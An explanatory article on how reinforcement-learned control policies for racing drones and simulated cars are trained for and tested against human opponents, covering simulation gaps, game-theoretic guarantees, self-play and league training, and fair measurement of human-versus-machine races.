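# How learned control policies hold up against human opponents

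## What changes when a learned controller meets a human opponent?

A control policy is a function that turns what a machine senses into commands, many times a second. In racing drones, table tennis robots and simulated racing cars, this function is now often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Much of that training happens in simulation, where any opponents are usually other programs. Whether the trained policy still works against a person is hard to judge, partly because "works" can mean several things.

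### How a drone learns to race

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes 220-gram racing drones that flew against a Swiss national champion. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the drone's own position, velocity and orientation, the location of the next two gates, and the relative position and velocity of every other drone. It returns the total thrust and the speed of rotation about each of three axes, which a simpler onboard controller converts into motor commands. At its top speed of 22 metres per second, the drone travels 44 centimetres between policy outputs, and the gates are 1.5 metres wide.

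Engineers specify a reward, not the manoeuvres. A training algorithm then runs many simulated flights and adjusts the network, batch by batch, toward the commands that led to more reward than expected. The drone earns one point for every metre it gets closer to the next gate. It loses points for fast rotation and for coming within 20 centimetres of a rival, and a crash usually ends the flight with a penalty. The drone also gets a small bonus for rank. The leader of four drones gets 0.01 points per command, compared with about 0.3 for ordinary progress at racing pace. A reward's value falls by 1.5 per cent for each fiftieth of a second of delay, so a point one second ahead is worth slightly less than half a point now.

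The training took 200 million such steps, which ran in simulation in 27 hours on one graphics card. Real flights would have taken about 46 days nonstop and wrecked many drones.

### Two gaps to cross

A policy trained in a simulator may come to depend on the simulator's errors. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) call the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap, and the resulting difference in a policy's expected reward the performance gap. A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap, because a policy that tolerates errors can do well in reality even if its simulator was mediocre.

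The reality gap can make a controller fail completely, though. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) took three controllers that all completed a track under idealised simulated conditions, then made either the simulated aerodynamics or the simulated sensing more realistic. None of the three could finish a single lap. Their own drone, Swift, coped, but it had an advantage the others lacked in that test, because the team had corrected its simulator using errors measured in about 50 seconds of real flight. Geles and colleagues instead varied thrust and drag at random by 10 per cent during training, varied mass by 5 per cent, and delayed commands by up to 40 milliseconds. They also made the problem easier by tracking every drone with 42 cameras around the hall. The policy then flew real drones with no further training, which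 researchers call zero-shot transfer, and completed all 13 of its solo trials, which suggests that the reality gap was no longer much of an obstacle, at least on that track.

The other gap, which a solo trial cannot test, is the opponent gap, the difference between the artificial opponents used in training and human ones. It can be classed as part of the reality gap, and Aljalbout and colleagues list human behaviour among that gap's sources because simulators usually replace people with simplified agents on preset paths. However, the usual remedies for the reality gap work poorly for human opponents. An engineer who knows a drone's approximate mass can vary it by 5 per cent in simulation and be fairly confident that the range includes the true value, but there is no comparable list of numbers to vary for a pilot.

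A learned controller can struggle against an unfamiliar opponent even when that opponent isn't human. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained small drones to race in pairs, then tested their best policy in real flight against rivals it had never met. One rival had transferred badly from simulation and flew erratically, yet all three races against it ended in draws. The better policy crashed twice while it had a clear lead and once at the start, when both drones rushed for the same gate. Three races is a very small sample, but the same policy on the same hardware had beaten a more capable rival on the same track. The opponent's behavior is therefore the most obvious explanation, and it is the one Pasumarti and colleagues give.

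Human opponents have habits that a policy's training opponents may or may not share, and nobody knows beforehand which ones they do. Kaufmann and colleagues noticed that human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead, to lower the risk of a crash, and keep racing after a collision if the drone still flies. The champion who raced against the drones of Geles and colleagues said that falling behind early pushes a pilot to take riskier lines. A learned policy can also adjust to the state of a race. The policy of Pasumarti and colleagues slowed from a mean of 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second once its rival had crashed.

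People also learn between rounds. In these drone races, the policy stays fixed once training ends, but the pilot starts the fifth race with experience from the first four. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) distinguishes Markov policies, which pick actions from the current state alone, from general policies, which may use the entire history of play. A human opponent follows a general policy.

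A race against a person does not necessarily test how a controller responds to an opponent. Swift was trained alone, received no information about its opponent, and pushed for the fastest expected time whatever the other drone did. Geles and colleagues point out that it led from start to finish in every race it completed. With the human behind, the two drones hardly interacted in those races. However, four of Swift's ten losses came from a collision with the opponent.

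### Racing as a game

Ordinary reinforcement learning rests on a mathematical model called the Markov decision process, in which one learner acts in an environment whose rules never change. Other agents can only be part of the scenery. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed a different footing in 1994. A Markov game consists of a set of states (for a race, where every drone is and how it is moving), a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the chances of each next state from the present state plus one action by every player. Each player also has a reward of its own. Geles and colleagues train each drone to maximise its expected reward, which depends on two things, its own policy $\pi$ and the policies $\sigma$ of everyone else:

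$$u(\pi, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \;\middle|\; \pi, \sigma \,\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the drone's reward at the first step, $r_1$ is its reward at the next, and so on to the last step $T$. The discount is $\gamma$ (0.985 for these drones). The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all the ways the race could go under those policies.

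The engineer controls only one of the two policies in the formula. The other, $\sigma$, represents programs during training. In a mixed race, where people and machines compete on the same track at the same time, it represents a person, either alone or alongside programs. The average is then taken over different races, so the policy that was best in training may not be best in the mixed race.

A policy that wins almost every game against one opponent may win far fewer against another. Littman trained two policies for a simple grid version of soccer, one against an opponent that moved at random and one against another learner. Against the random opponent, they won 99.4 and 99.5 per cent of games. Against a simple hand-written opponent, the first won 26.1 per cent and the second 76.3 per cent. Littman attributed the second policy's success to luck, since its defence happened to suit that opponent,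 and he thought a slightly different opponent would have reversed the result.

### When an equilibrium protects against anyone

*Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* defines a zero-sum game as one in which the two players' rewards always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the rewards can add up to anything. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

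Suppose $\pi^*$ and $\sigma^*$ are such a pair in a two-player zero-sum game, and write $u(\pi, \sigma)$ for the first player's expected reward. The second player's reward is then $-u(\pi, \sigma)$. Since the second player cannot gain by leaving $\sigma^*$, we have $-u(\pi^*, \sigma) \le -u(\pi^*, \sigma^*)$ for every other strategy $\sigma$. Flip the signs and this becomes

$$u(\pi^*, \sigma) \ge u(\pi^*, \sigma^*) \quad \text{for every } \sigma.$$

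The first player gets at least the equilibrium result against any opponent $\sigma$, whether $\sigma$ is a program, a champion, or a champion who has studied the last ten rounds.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain that playing an equilibrium strategy guarantees only that a player will not lose in expectation, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players alternate sides. Their example is rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to choose each option with equal probability. This strategy breaks even on average against any opponent. A player who departs from it to exploit an opponent's habits becomes exploitable.

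The guarantee also requires an equilibrium, or something near one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the distance from equilibrium by pitting each of two policies against its best possible opponent and taking the gap between the two results. Nobody can compute the best possible opponent for a racing drone, so one can only train a challenger and see how it does. Littman's two soccer policies won no games against challengers trained in this way. Finally, the guarantee covers only the game in the simulator. If the real drone has less thrust than the simulated one, or the human can do something that the simulated opponents could not, the real race is a different game from the one that was solved.

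An equilibrium policy's guaranteed minimum reward mostly doesn't apply to racing. The step that flips the signs requires that whatever lowers my reward raises my opponent's. If a collision lowers both our rewards, my opponent may have no reason to cause one. But the equilibrium condition only concerns my opponent's incentives, so it doesn't guarantee that I will get at least my equilibrium reward against a person who blunders or misjudges what I am about to do.

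A duel is zero-sum if only the winner counts, because a double crash can be scored as a draw. But a double crash costs both sides money, and the rewards used in training differ from the scoreboard. Pasumarti and colleagues call two-drone racing a general-sum game. Their drones get ten points for passing a gate in the lead and five for passing it behind, so both can do well at once. Geles and colleagues mainly reward progress, which every drone can make, and add a small term for rank.

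When players share some interests, a learned policy can also fail because the other player follows a different convention. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a simple example in which two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both score 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Matching on either choice is an equilibrium. But a player who learned *a* with one partner scores nothing with a stranger who learned *b*, even though both learned equilibrium strategies. Two drones that reach a gate together face much the same problem if they have learned different conventions about who goes high and who goes low.

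With three or more players, the guarantee fails even when the rewards add up to zero. MacQueen and Wright describe a game in which player 0 can relax or defend while players 1 and 2 each choose whom to attack. If player 0 relaxes and the other two attack each other, their attacks cancel out and everyone scores zero. This is an equilibrium, which requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If player 1 alone switched to attacking player 0, its loss to player 2 would cancel the gain. But if players 1 and 2 both switch, each of them gains and player 0 loses to both.

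MacQueen and Wright call the possible shortfall vulnerability: the reward a strategy gets with its equilibrium partners, minus the worst it could get from any opponents in some chosen set,

$$\text{Vul}_i(s, S'_{-i}) = u_i(s) - \min_{s'_{-i} \in S'_{-i}} u_i(s_i, s'_{-i}).$$

In this formula, $s$ is the full list of players' strategies, $s_i$ is player $i$'s own strategy, and $S'_{-i}$ is the set of strategies opponents might use. The formula would give a worst-case version of the opponent gap if $S'_{-i}$ contained exactly the ways people race, but nobody can write down that set.

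A policy without a guarantee can still perform well against humans. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker, a setting where its methods carried no known strong guarantee. It learned the core of its strategy by self-play, playing against copies of itself without using any human games. This suggests that the absence of a proof is weak evidence of a bad player. But the comparison with racing is limited because poker carries no risk of mid-air collisions, so evidence about races with several competitors has to come from racing itself.

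### Winning, finishing and not endangering others

Such evidence is easy to misread because people use "robust" to mean at least three different things: that a policy keeps winning against new opponents, that it keeps finishing races, or that it doesn't harm others on the track.

In the 64,000 four-drone races that Geles and colleagues simulated, the opponent-blind policies won most often, but they also crashed the most and failed to finish the majority of their races. When four copies of such a policy race each other, they take the same line and have an 85 per cent chance of a collision at the first gate. Geles and colleagues concede that the wins may outweigh the crashes where only first place matters.

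A policy can also finish a race without sparing its opponents, though this is harder to see. Finishing is usually measured by race completion, the share of a race's gates that a competitor passes before it finishes or crashes out. In the five one-against-one races between the policy and the human champion, the policy's race completion was 100 per cent even though there was one mid-air contact. That figure is correct, but it doesn't measure who caused the contact or what it did to the other drone. Assessing that requires other measures, such as the safety margin, the distance or time that a machine keeps between itself and anything it could hit. In drone racing, the pilot stands well away from the track and a collision damages hardware. In the warehouses and city airspace that Geles and colleagues have in mind for later, people may be in the way, and finishing first will matter little.

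The equilibrium guarantee, where it holds, applies only to the reward, so it covers finishing and the safety of others only if the reward includes them. But penalizing both sides for a collision makes the game general-sum, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

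## How is a controller trained for opponents it has never met?

No proof protects a racing drone against a stranger, so engineers rely on choosing its training opponents well. In the notation used above, the learner looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward over some mix $P$ of opponents:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim P}\left[\,u(\pi,\sigma)\,\right]$$

Training regimes differ mainly in which opponents they include in $P$. None of the racing policies described here was trained against a human, so they will cope with one only if learning to handle the opponents in $P$ happens to be enough. Because the formula takes an average, an opponent that appears once in a thousand races has almost no effect on the result, however badly the learner does against it.

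Geles and colleagues compared four training regimes in the same simulator, with mostly the same settings. All four use proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that removes the incentive to change any command's probability by more than about 20 per cent per batch of flights.

### The reward

For each command that doesn't end the flight, a drone receives

$$r_t = \lambda_1 (d_{t-1} - d_t) \;-\; \lambda_2 \lVert \omega_t \rVert \;-\; r_t^{\text{prox}} \;+\; \lambda_3\, \frac{N - (\text{rank}_t - 1)}{N}$$

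Here $d_t$ is the distance to the centre of the next gate, $\omega_t$ the drone's rate of rotation, $N$ the number of drones and $\text{rank}_t$ the drone's current place. The coefficients are $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.005$ and $\lambda_3 = 0.01$. The proximity penalty $r_t^{\text{prox}}$ is zero unless the nearest opponent is within 20 centimetres, which is twice the collision radius $d_{\text{col}}$. Inside that distance it is

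$$r_t^{\text{prox}} = \left(\lambda_4 \lVert v_t \rVert + 1\right) \exp\!\left(-\lambda_5\, \frac{d_{\text{opp}} - d_{\text{col}}}{d_{\text{col}}}\right)$$

where $v_t$ is the drone's velocity, $d_{\text{opp}}$ the distance to that opponent, $\lambda_4 = 0.01$ and $\lambda_5 = 7$.

Moving from last place to first in a four-drone race adds only 0.0075 points per command, the same as flying 7.5 millimetres closer to the gate. The proximity penalty is about 0.001 at 20 centimetres and rises to about 1.2 on contact at top speed.

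A drone that collides loses one point plus an amount that depends on what it hit. For walls and other drones, the extra penalty grows with the speed of impact, and for gates it grows with the square of the distance by which the drone missed. A collision normally ends the flight, but in the simulator the flight continues after one in ten collisions between drones, because real drones sometimes stay in the air after colliding.

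### Training alone and training with partners

An opponent-blind policy learns on an empty track. It flies faster laps than policies from the other training regimes, but when copies of it race each other, they usually collide at the first gate.

One remedy is to have several learners race each other from the start of training. In independent joint training, four drones learn in the same simulated races. Each has its own policy network and its own value network, which estimates future reward and is used only during training, and each learns only from its own flights. All four observe one another, and within the group they avoid each other almost perfectly. This skill did not fully carry over when Geles and colleagues raced one of these policies against copies of itself, and race completion dropped to about 60 per cent.

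The four drones had in effect divided up the track. If drone B usually passes the first gate on the left, drone A collects more reward by passing on the right, and every race with B reinforces that choice. A receives B's position fifty times a second but gains nothing by using it, because B is always on the left. If four copies of A race each other, they all go right. MacQueen and Wright's matching game has the same structure.

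So besides receiving information about its opponents, a policy has to train in races where that information changes the best command.

### Self-play against saved copies

Self-play removes the fixed roles by training only one learner. Every 100 iterations, out of 5,500, the program saves a frozen copy of the learner's network, called a checkpoint, to use as an opponent. Recent checkpoints tend to fly the same lines as the learner, so it can't rely on the other drone going elsewhere. It has to use the positions and speeds it observes to avoid crashing.

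Older checkpoints serve another purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains only against its latest copy can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor every time without getting any better. Old opponents make this kind of forgetting costly. Geles and colleagues draw checkpoint $k$ out of $K$ with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{k^{0.9}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} j^{0.9}}$$

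where $k = 1$ is the oldest. Training produces about 55 checkpoints, and since $55^{0.9} \approx 36.8$, the program ends up drawing the newest about 37 times as often as the oldest. The newest gets 3.4 per cent of the draws and the oldest 0.09 per cent, while the more recent half of the collection gets over 70 per cent. A beginner's clumsy flying never quite disappears from training, but the learner sees very little of it.

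However, all these checkpoints come from one training run and share the same habits. The learner may finish training without ever facing a skilled opponent that ignores it completely, as an opponent-blind policy does and a reckless pilot might.

### Adding a league

League training adds opponents other than the learner's own checkpoints. In Geles and colleagues' version, the learner faces its own checkpoints 75 per cent of the time and a fixed pool of 20 policies 25 per cent of the time. Four policies in the pool are opponent-blind. The other 16 were saved at various stages of training from a group of four jointly trained drones. If the program draws evenly from the pool, only about 5 per cent of all opponents are opponent-blind.

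To compare the regimes, the team built a test pool with four policies from each, plus four league policies with a simpler network. They drew 1,000 line-ups of four drones from this pool and raced each one from 64 sets of starting positions, which gave the 64,000 simulated races.

| Regime | Opponents in training | Average lap | Against the mixed test pool | Against its own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
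| Opponent-blind | None | 4.93 s | Fails to finish most races | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate (four drones) |
| Independent joint training | Three partners learning at the same time | 5.02 s | Fewer crashes, but unreliable with unfamiliar opponents | About 60% completion |
| Self-play | Its own checkpoints | 5.06 s | About 80% completion | About 90% completion (four drones) |
| League | 75% checkpoints, 25% fixed pool | 4.96 s | Highest completion of all regimes | About 90% completion (four drones), 56% (eight drones) |

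League policies were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower than the opponent-blind ones and had the highest race completion. However, the test somewhat favours them because its pool contained opponent-blind and jointly trained policies, and league training had included both kinds while self-play had included neither. Some of the league's lead over self-play may therefore come from familiarity with these kinds of opponent rather than a general ability to handle unfamiliar ones. A stricter test would use opponents trained by a method that none of the policies had encountered in training.

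The races between copies mostly test how a policy handles crowding. The league policy had trained with three opponents, and its completion fell gradually as the field grew to eight drones. League policies crashed in 23.30 per cent of cases, averaged over all field sizes, and opponent-blind policies crashed in 77.99 per cent.

That is a reduction of 70 per cent, but it probably overstates the benefit against people. Copies are about the worst opponents an opponent-blind policy could have, because they all aim for the same place at the same moment. A human pilot usually flies a different line. Swift also trained alone, yet most of its losses to human pilots didn't come from collisions with the opponent.

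### The network, the curriculum and the air

The number of opponents varies from race to race, and their order in the input is arbitrary. The policy receives six numbers for each opponent, three for relative position and three for relative velocity. A network that took these numbers as one long list would have to learn separately that a rival just ahead matters as much in the third slot as in the first.

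Geles and colleagues avoid this with an attention encoder. It contains four learned queries, and each query produces a weighted average of the information about all opponents. Leaving out a scaling constant, the calculation is

$$z = \sum_j w_j\, B x_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot A x_j)}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot A x_i)}$$

where $x_j$ holds the six numbers for opponent $j$, $q$ is the query, and $A$ and $B$ are matrices that training adjusts. Reordering the opponents leaves the sum unchanged, and an extra opponent simply adds a term. When the team replaced the encoder with a plain list that had room for ten opponents and zeros in the empty places, the drones hit gates more often than they hit each other. Apparently the badly arranged inputs disturbed even the basic flying.

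The encoder's output goes into a recurrent layer, which carries information from one command to the next. In principle, this lets a policy adjust to a particular opponent during a race even though its weights no longer change. All the policies in the comparison have this memory, so the results don't show how much it helps.

A drone that can't yet fly learns little from having rivals, so training follows a curriculum. At first the learner can't see its opponents and passes through them. The gates are twice their normal size at first, then shrink. The share of flights that begin at the start of the race, where the drones are most crowded, rises from 5 per cent early in training to 95 per cent by the end. The rest begin elsewhere around the track.

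Besides randomising the thrust, drag, mass and delays described earlier, the simulator randomly varies torque and rotational inertia by 10 per cent, moves the starting position by up to half a metre and tilts the drone by up to 20 degrees. It also adds noise to the measurements and sometimes withholds an opponent's position.

Another addition is downwash, the jet of air that propellers push down onto anything below. The simulator releases particles under each rotor at an initial speed of

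$$v = \sqrt{\frac{T}{2\rho A_{\text{prop}}}}$$

where $T$ is thrust, $\rho$ the density of air and $A_{\text{prop}}$ the area the propeller sweeps. For these drones at full thrust, this works out at about 18 metres per second, not far below their top speed. The team checked the effect by flying two drones in circles, one half a metre below the other. Policies that had trained with simulated downwash sped up and moved ahead of the wake. Policies that had trained without it stayed in the wake or drifted behind.

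Engineers can close part of the opponent gap by simulating downwash, because the air behaves the same way whoever is flying the drone above, but the part due to the pilot's decisions remains.

### Rewarding the win instead of the progress

Pasumarti and colleagues changed the reward and kept the training opponents simple. Two drones learn together, each with its own networks, and the researchers keep whichever collected more reward. A drone gets 50 points for completing a lap in the lead, on top of the 10 or 5 points for each gate. It loses 2 points for a crash and 0.1 for a contact that isn't terminal, plus a small penalty for fast rotation. It gets no reward for moving closer to a gate.

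The researchers dropped the progress reward because it penalises any move away from the next gate, even when an obstacle makes that move necessary. In simulation, a policy trained with this reward and without a competitor completed all 50 test runs on an open figure-of-eight track, but none when the track had obstacles. Rewarding wins instead, still without a competitor, only partly solved the problem. The resulting policy completed 98 per cent of its runs on the figure-of-eight with obstacles, but none on a harder track with obstacles.

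The version trained with a competitor won an average of 91.17 per cent of its simulated races. It raced 50 times on each of four track layouts against each of three policies it hadn't trained with. The average reflects both the ability to beat a rival and the ability to finish the course. Many of the wins required only finishing, because the two rivals that had trained on progress failed on the obstacle tracks.

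The open figure-of-eight is a better test against unfamiliar opponents. The policy won every race there against the solo progress policy, but only 62 per cent against the solo win-only policy and 66 per cent against a jointly trained progress policy. Pasumarti and colleagues explain that the rivals often collided with it or behaved in ways it hadn't encountered in training.

In real flight, each pairing raced only three times. On the harder track without obstacles, the policy won two races against the solo progress policy and drew the third after a collision. It also transferred better from simulation, as its average speed differed from the simulated value by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the solo progress policy. But it drew all three races against the erratic rival described earlier, which suggests that competing with a single partner had given it too little experience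 with bad flying.

The apparent conflict with the results of Geles and colleagues, whose jointly trained drones did badly outside their own group, may come from the very different tests. With two drones on the track, the faster one can often pull away and stop interacting, and a win rate doesn't measure how a policy would do in a crowd. Neither team tried a win-only reward with a league. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest wider randomisation during training and adaptation during the race as possible remedies, and a league would be one way to widen the randomisation.

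### Bringing people into the training

Human data can be used in training in two ways. A model of human flying can be added to the opponents, $\sigma$, which leaves the learner free to fly in its own way, or the data can constrain the learner's policy, $\pi$, so that it behaves more like a person. Geles and colleagues suggest adding human models to their league in future. Most of the relevant experiments so far have used simulated cars and focused on constraining the learner.

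*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for training without human data. In its simulator, Gigaflow, up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share one network and learn over 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. Each road user's reward has random weights for things like collisions, red lights and staying in lane, and nobody can observe anyone else's weights. The same network therefore produces cautious drivers as well as a few willing to drive against the traffic. The simulator also makes up to 5 per cent of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. These variations widen $P$ much as a league does, but without a separate pool of policies.

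The resulting policy scored 93.8 out of 100 on nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from recordings of real traffic, where the best earlier method had scored 92.2. The recordings supply the starting positions. After that, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that accelerates a car towards its preferred speed and slows it as the gap ahead closes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe such tests as driving among human participants, which is therefore true only in a limited sense. On another benchmark, Waymax, the other cars follow the recorded routes of human drivers, but the same model controls their speed. The policy had 187 collisions there in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged that it could have avoided only five of them. The team's figure of over 3 million kilometres between incidents comes from traffic made up entirely of copies of the policy, all set to drive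 cautiously.

The policy also scored 0.62 on a measure of how closely its driving resembled recorded human driving. The human recordings themselves score 0.72 and a simulation in which nothing moves scores 0.50, so the policy's score is a little over halfway from the motionless simulation to the human recordings.

Two other studies make it unclear how much self-play contributes to scores like these. *CaRL* (2025) reports 93.1 on the same nuPlan test with a thousandth of the data, and describes self-play as a complementary technique that might help with varied traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a self-play policy with one that trained as the only learning car among other traffic, and found no consistent advantage for self-play. A policy may not need much skill with unfamiliar drivers to do well in a test where the other cars all follow simple rules.

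Conventions are harder to learn through self-play. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed the Gigaflow approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks about a tenth of the size. Their cars scored much lower than Gigaflow's. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters. Hiding the give-way lines from the cars changed the outcome only once.

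The reward had no penalty for crossing a give-way line, so the cars found another way to decide who went first. This works between copies of the same controller, but a human driver would wait on the side road and wouldn't expect to stop on the main road. The jointly trained drones failed in the same way, except that here the unfamiliar drivers are a whole population that shares a highway code.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to steer self-play towards human conventions with very little data. They first trained a network to imitate a small sample of recorded driving, which they took from the data-collecting car in each scene and treated as human driving. They then froze this network as an anchor $\tau$ and ran self-play with a penalty for departing from it. Training minimises

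$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big) \right]$$

The first term is the ordinary training objective. In the second, $o$ is what the car observes, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ from the anchor's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward was otherwise one point for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or leaving the road.

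The team tested the policies by replaying recorded traffic around them. Without an anchor, the policy caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenarios. An anchor based on half an hour of human driving reduced this to 0.7 per cent, and one based on three hours reduced it to 0.6 per cent. A model trained by imitation on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6 per cent. The anchor also made the collisions milder. The change of speed exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3 per cent of the unanchored policy's collisions, compared with 2.0 per cent of an anchored policy's.

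The improvement is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because the anchored policies left the road more often. With half an hour of human data, they did so in 1.4 per cent of scenarios, up from 0.6 per cent, and the share of scenarios a car completed without colliding or leaving the road rose only from 96.7 to 96.8 per cent. Three hours of data raised that share only to 97.3 per cent. Still, the human data reduced collisions with other cars, which are usually worse than leaving the road.

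Replayed drivers also can't react to anything, so they follow their recorded human paths even into the back of a stationary car. The rule-based cars in nuPlan do react, but they aren't human. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still an open question how well either kind of test predicts behaviour on the road. *SPACeR* (2025) instead uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play, but this too constrains the learner.

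Anchoring a controller to human behaviour is less attractive for a racing drone than for a car. Road users mostly want to avoid each other, so a car gains by sharing their conventions. A racing drone that flew more like its human opponent might become more predictable to that opponent, and would give up some of the speed it needs to win. Training against a model of the human avoids both problems. The model might not need much data, if half an hour can make a difference on the road, and the champion who raced the drones of Geles and colleagues practised for two hours beforehand. But practice flights would mostly show which lines he prefers, and not much of what he does when another drone is about to take the gate in front of him.

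## How is a contest between humans and machines measured?

Only a race can show how a pilot flies with another drone alongside, and there have been few races against people. Geles and colleagues held nine. With so few races, which side looks better can depend on what is counted and on differences in equipment, sensing and practice.

### Wins and times

Winning a drone race depends on both flying fast and staying in the air. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a drone that won a knockout against human pilots in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers' results list no finishing time for any of the three pilots it beat, or for the drone itself in the final. It presumably got further than its opponents, but we can't tell from the wins how much faster it was than a pilot who finished. In four other heats, pilots finished in 19.71 to 24.07 seconds, while the winning drone's recorded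 times were 16.59 and 17.18 seconds. But in three of those heats the pilot's opponent has no recorded time, and a pilot whose opponent has crashed has little reason to hurry.

A policy can also win most often and crash most often, as the opponent-blind policies did in the Zurich simulations. Suppose one of four drones crashes in 60 per cent of its races and wins the rest. If the other three are equally good and never crash, each wins only 20 per cent of races, half the reckless drone's share. But if first place earns three points, second two and third one, the reckless drone averages 1.2 points a race and the others average 1.6 each.

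Best times favour recklessness even more, because crashed runs have no time and are left out. They also improve with the number of attempts. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) compared an autonomous drone with three professional pilots, including the world champion Minchan Kim. The drone used a conventional planner, not a learned policy, but the number of attempts affects best times either way. In an arena with motion capture, Kim's best lap took 3.84 seconds and the drone's took 4.39, but the drone was faster on average, at 4.44 seconds to Kim's 4.71. Kim flew 196 laps and the drone 21. A random sample of 21 of Kim's laps would have only an 11 per cent chance of including his best one.

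Researchers sometimes deliberately compare a machine with the best human lap. *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2021) compared its drone with the run containing the pilots' best lap, on the grounds that this favours the pilots, who can't reliably repeat it. Beating such a lap is a hard test of a machine's speed, but it doesn't show that the machine is reliable.

A single outlier can also change a comparison of averages. One of Kim's laps took 15.75 seconds, presumably the one in which he flew 125 metres instead of the usual 51. Without that lap, his average falls to 4.65 seconds, the same as the drone's when it relied on its own sensors. Bosello and colleagues report a 1.27 per cent lead for that version of the drone, but the lead depends on one lap in 196. There is a case for keeping the lap, since going astray is part of racing, but the lead isn't evidence that the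 drone was faster on an ordinary lap.

### What an average completion rate leaves out

Race completion accounts for crashes, but the average doesn't show how many drones finished. When three policy-controlled drones raced the Swiss champion, Marvin Schaepper, in four races, their twelve runs averaged 91.67 per cent completion, or 231 of 252 gates (21 per run). Eleven runs could have been complete while the twelfth missed every gate, or all twelve could have ended in crashes with one or two gates left. In one race, two drones collided, which let the pilot finish second. If the collision put both out of the race, at most ten of the twelve runs were complete, or 83 per cent.

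The pilot's 53.33 per cent in the five duels is 56 gates out of 105, so he can't have finished more than two of them. His best duel time, 17.087 seconds, therefore comes from at most two finishes, while the policy's best, 16.280 seconds, comes from five.

His best finishing time against three drones was 25.776 seconds, although his best first lap in those races was slightly faster than his best in solo trials. Most likely he crashed on his faster attempts and finished a slower one. His best time therefore makes him look slow, even though best times usually favor competitors who take risks.

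A fairer summary is the median time over all starts, with unfinished races ranked behind finished ones. The pilot has no such median in the duels, because more than half of them ended early.

### Contacts, fault and points

A collision count should specify what the drone hit (a gate, a wall or the opponent) and have a denominator. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute Swift's ten losses to four collisions with the opponent, four with a gate and two cases of slower flying. That list leaves out any contact in the 15 races Swift won, so it isn't a collision rate. The best denominator would be the time that two drones spend close together, because a solo lap offers no opportunity for contact and a race in which the pilot crashes at the second gate offers very little after the crash.

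Even a complete count of contacts doesn't establish who was at fault. When Kim raced the autonomous drone in a hangar without motion capture, three contacts made the drone crash, while Kim recovered from two of them and crashed in the third. Blaming whoever crashed would put the drone at fault three times and Kim once, but that difference shows only that Kim was better at recovering. Assigning fault requires someone to apply a rule set beforehand, such as one requiring the following drone to leave room. Geles and colleagues don't assign fault for the one contact between pilot and machine in their races, but they have published the recorded trajectories, so others could try.

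Refereed sports avoid many of these problems. In table tennis, published rules settle who won each point, and a single match produces dozens of points, while a drone race produces one result. However, the scoring system exaggerates small differences. Suppose a player has a 55 per cent chance of winning each point, independent of the other points. In games to 11 with a two-point margin, that player wins about 69 per cent of games and about 82 per cent of best-of-five matches. Studies should report points as well as matches, because match results alone can make a small advantage look like dominance.

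### What makes a race fair

Identical hardware is the easiest condition to check. In the 2026 Zurich races, everyone flew the same 220-gram drone, with a thrust of 6.5 times its weight. Kaufmann and colleagues had added ballast to the pilots' drones to match the computer that Swift carried, and Bosello and colleagues filled plastic copies of the electronics with lead. But in the motion-capture arena, Bosello's autonomous drone flew each lap on a separate battery, while the pilot Kim averaged nearly seven laps per battery. A battery gives less power as it drains.

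A pilot who has to use the same hardware as the machine may also be unfamiliar with it. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) let its three champions fly their own drones, provided the drones had similar capabilities. Bosello and colleagues let pilots adjust the flight software and use their own radios and goggles.

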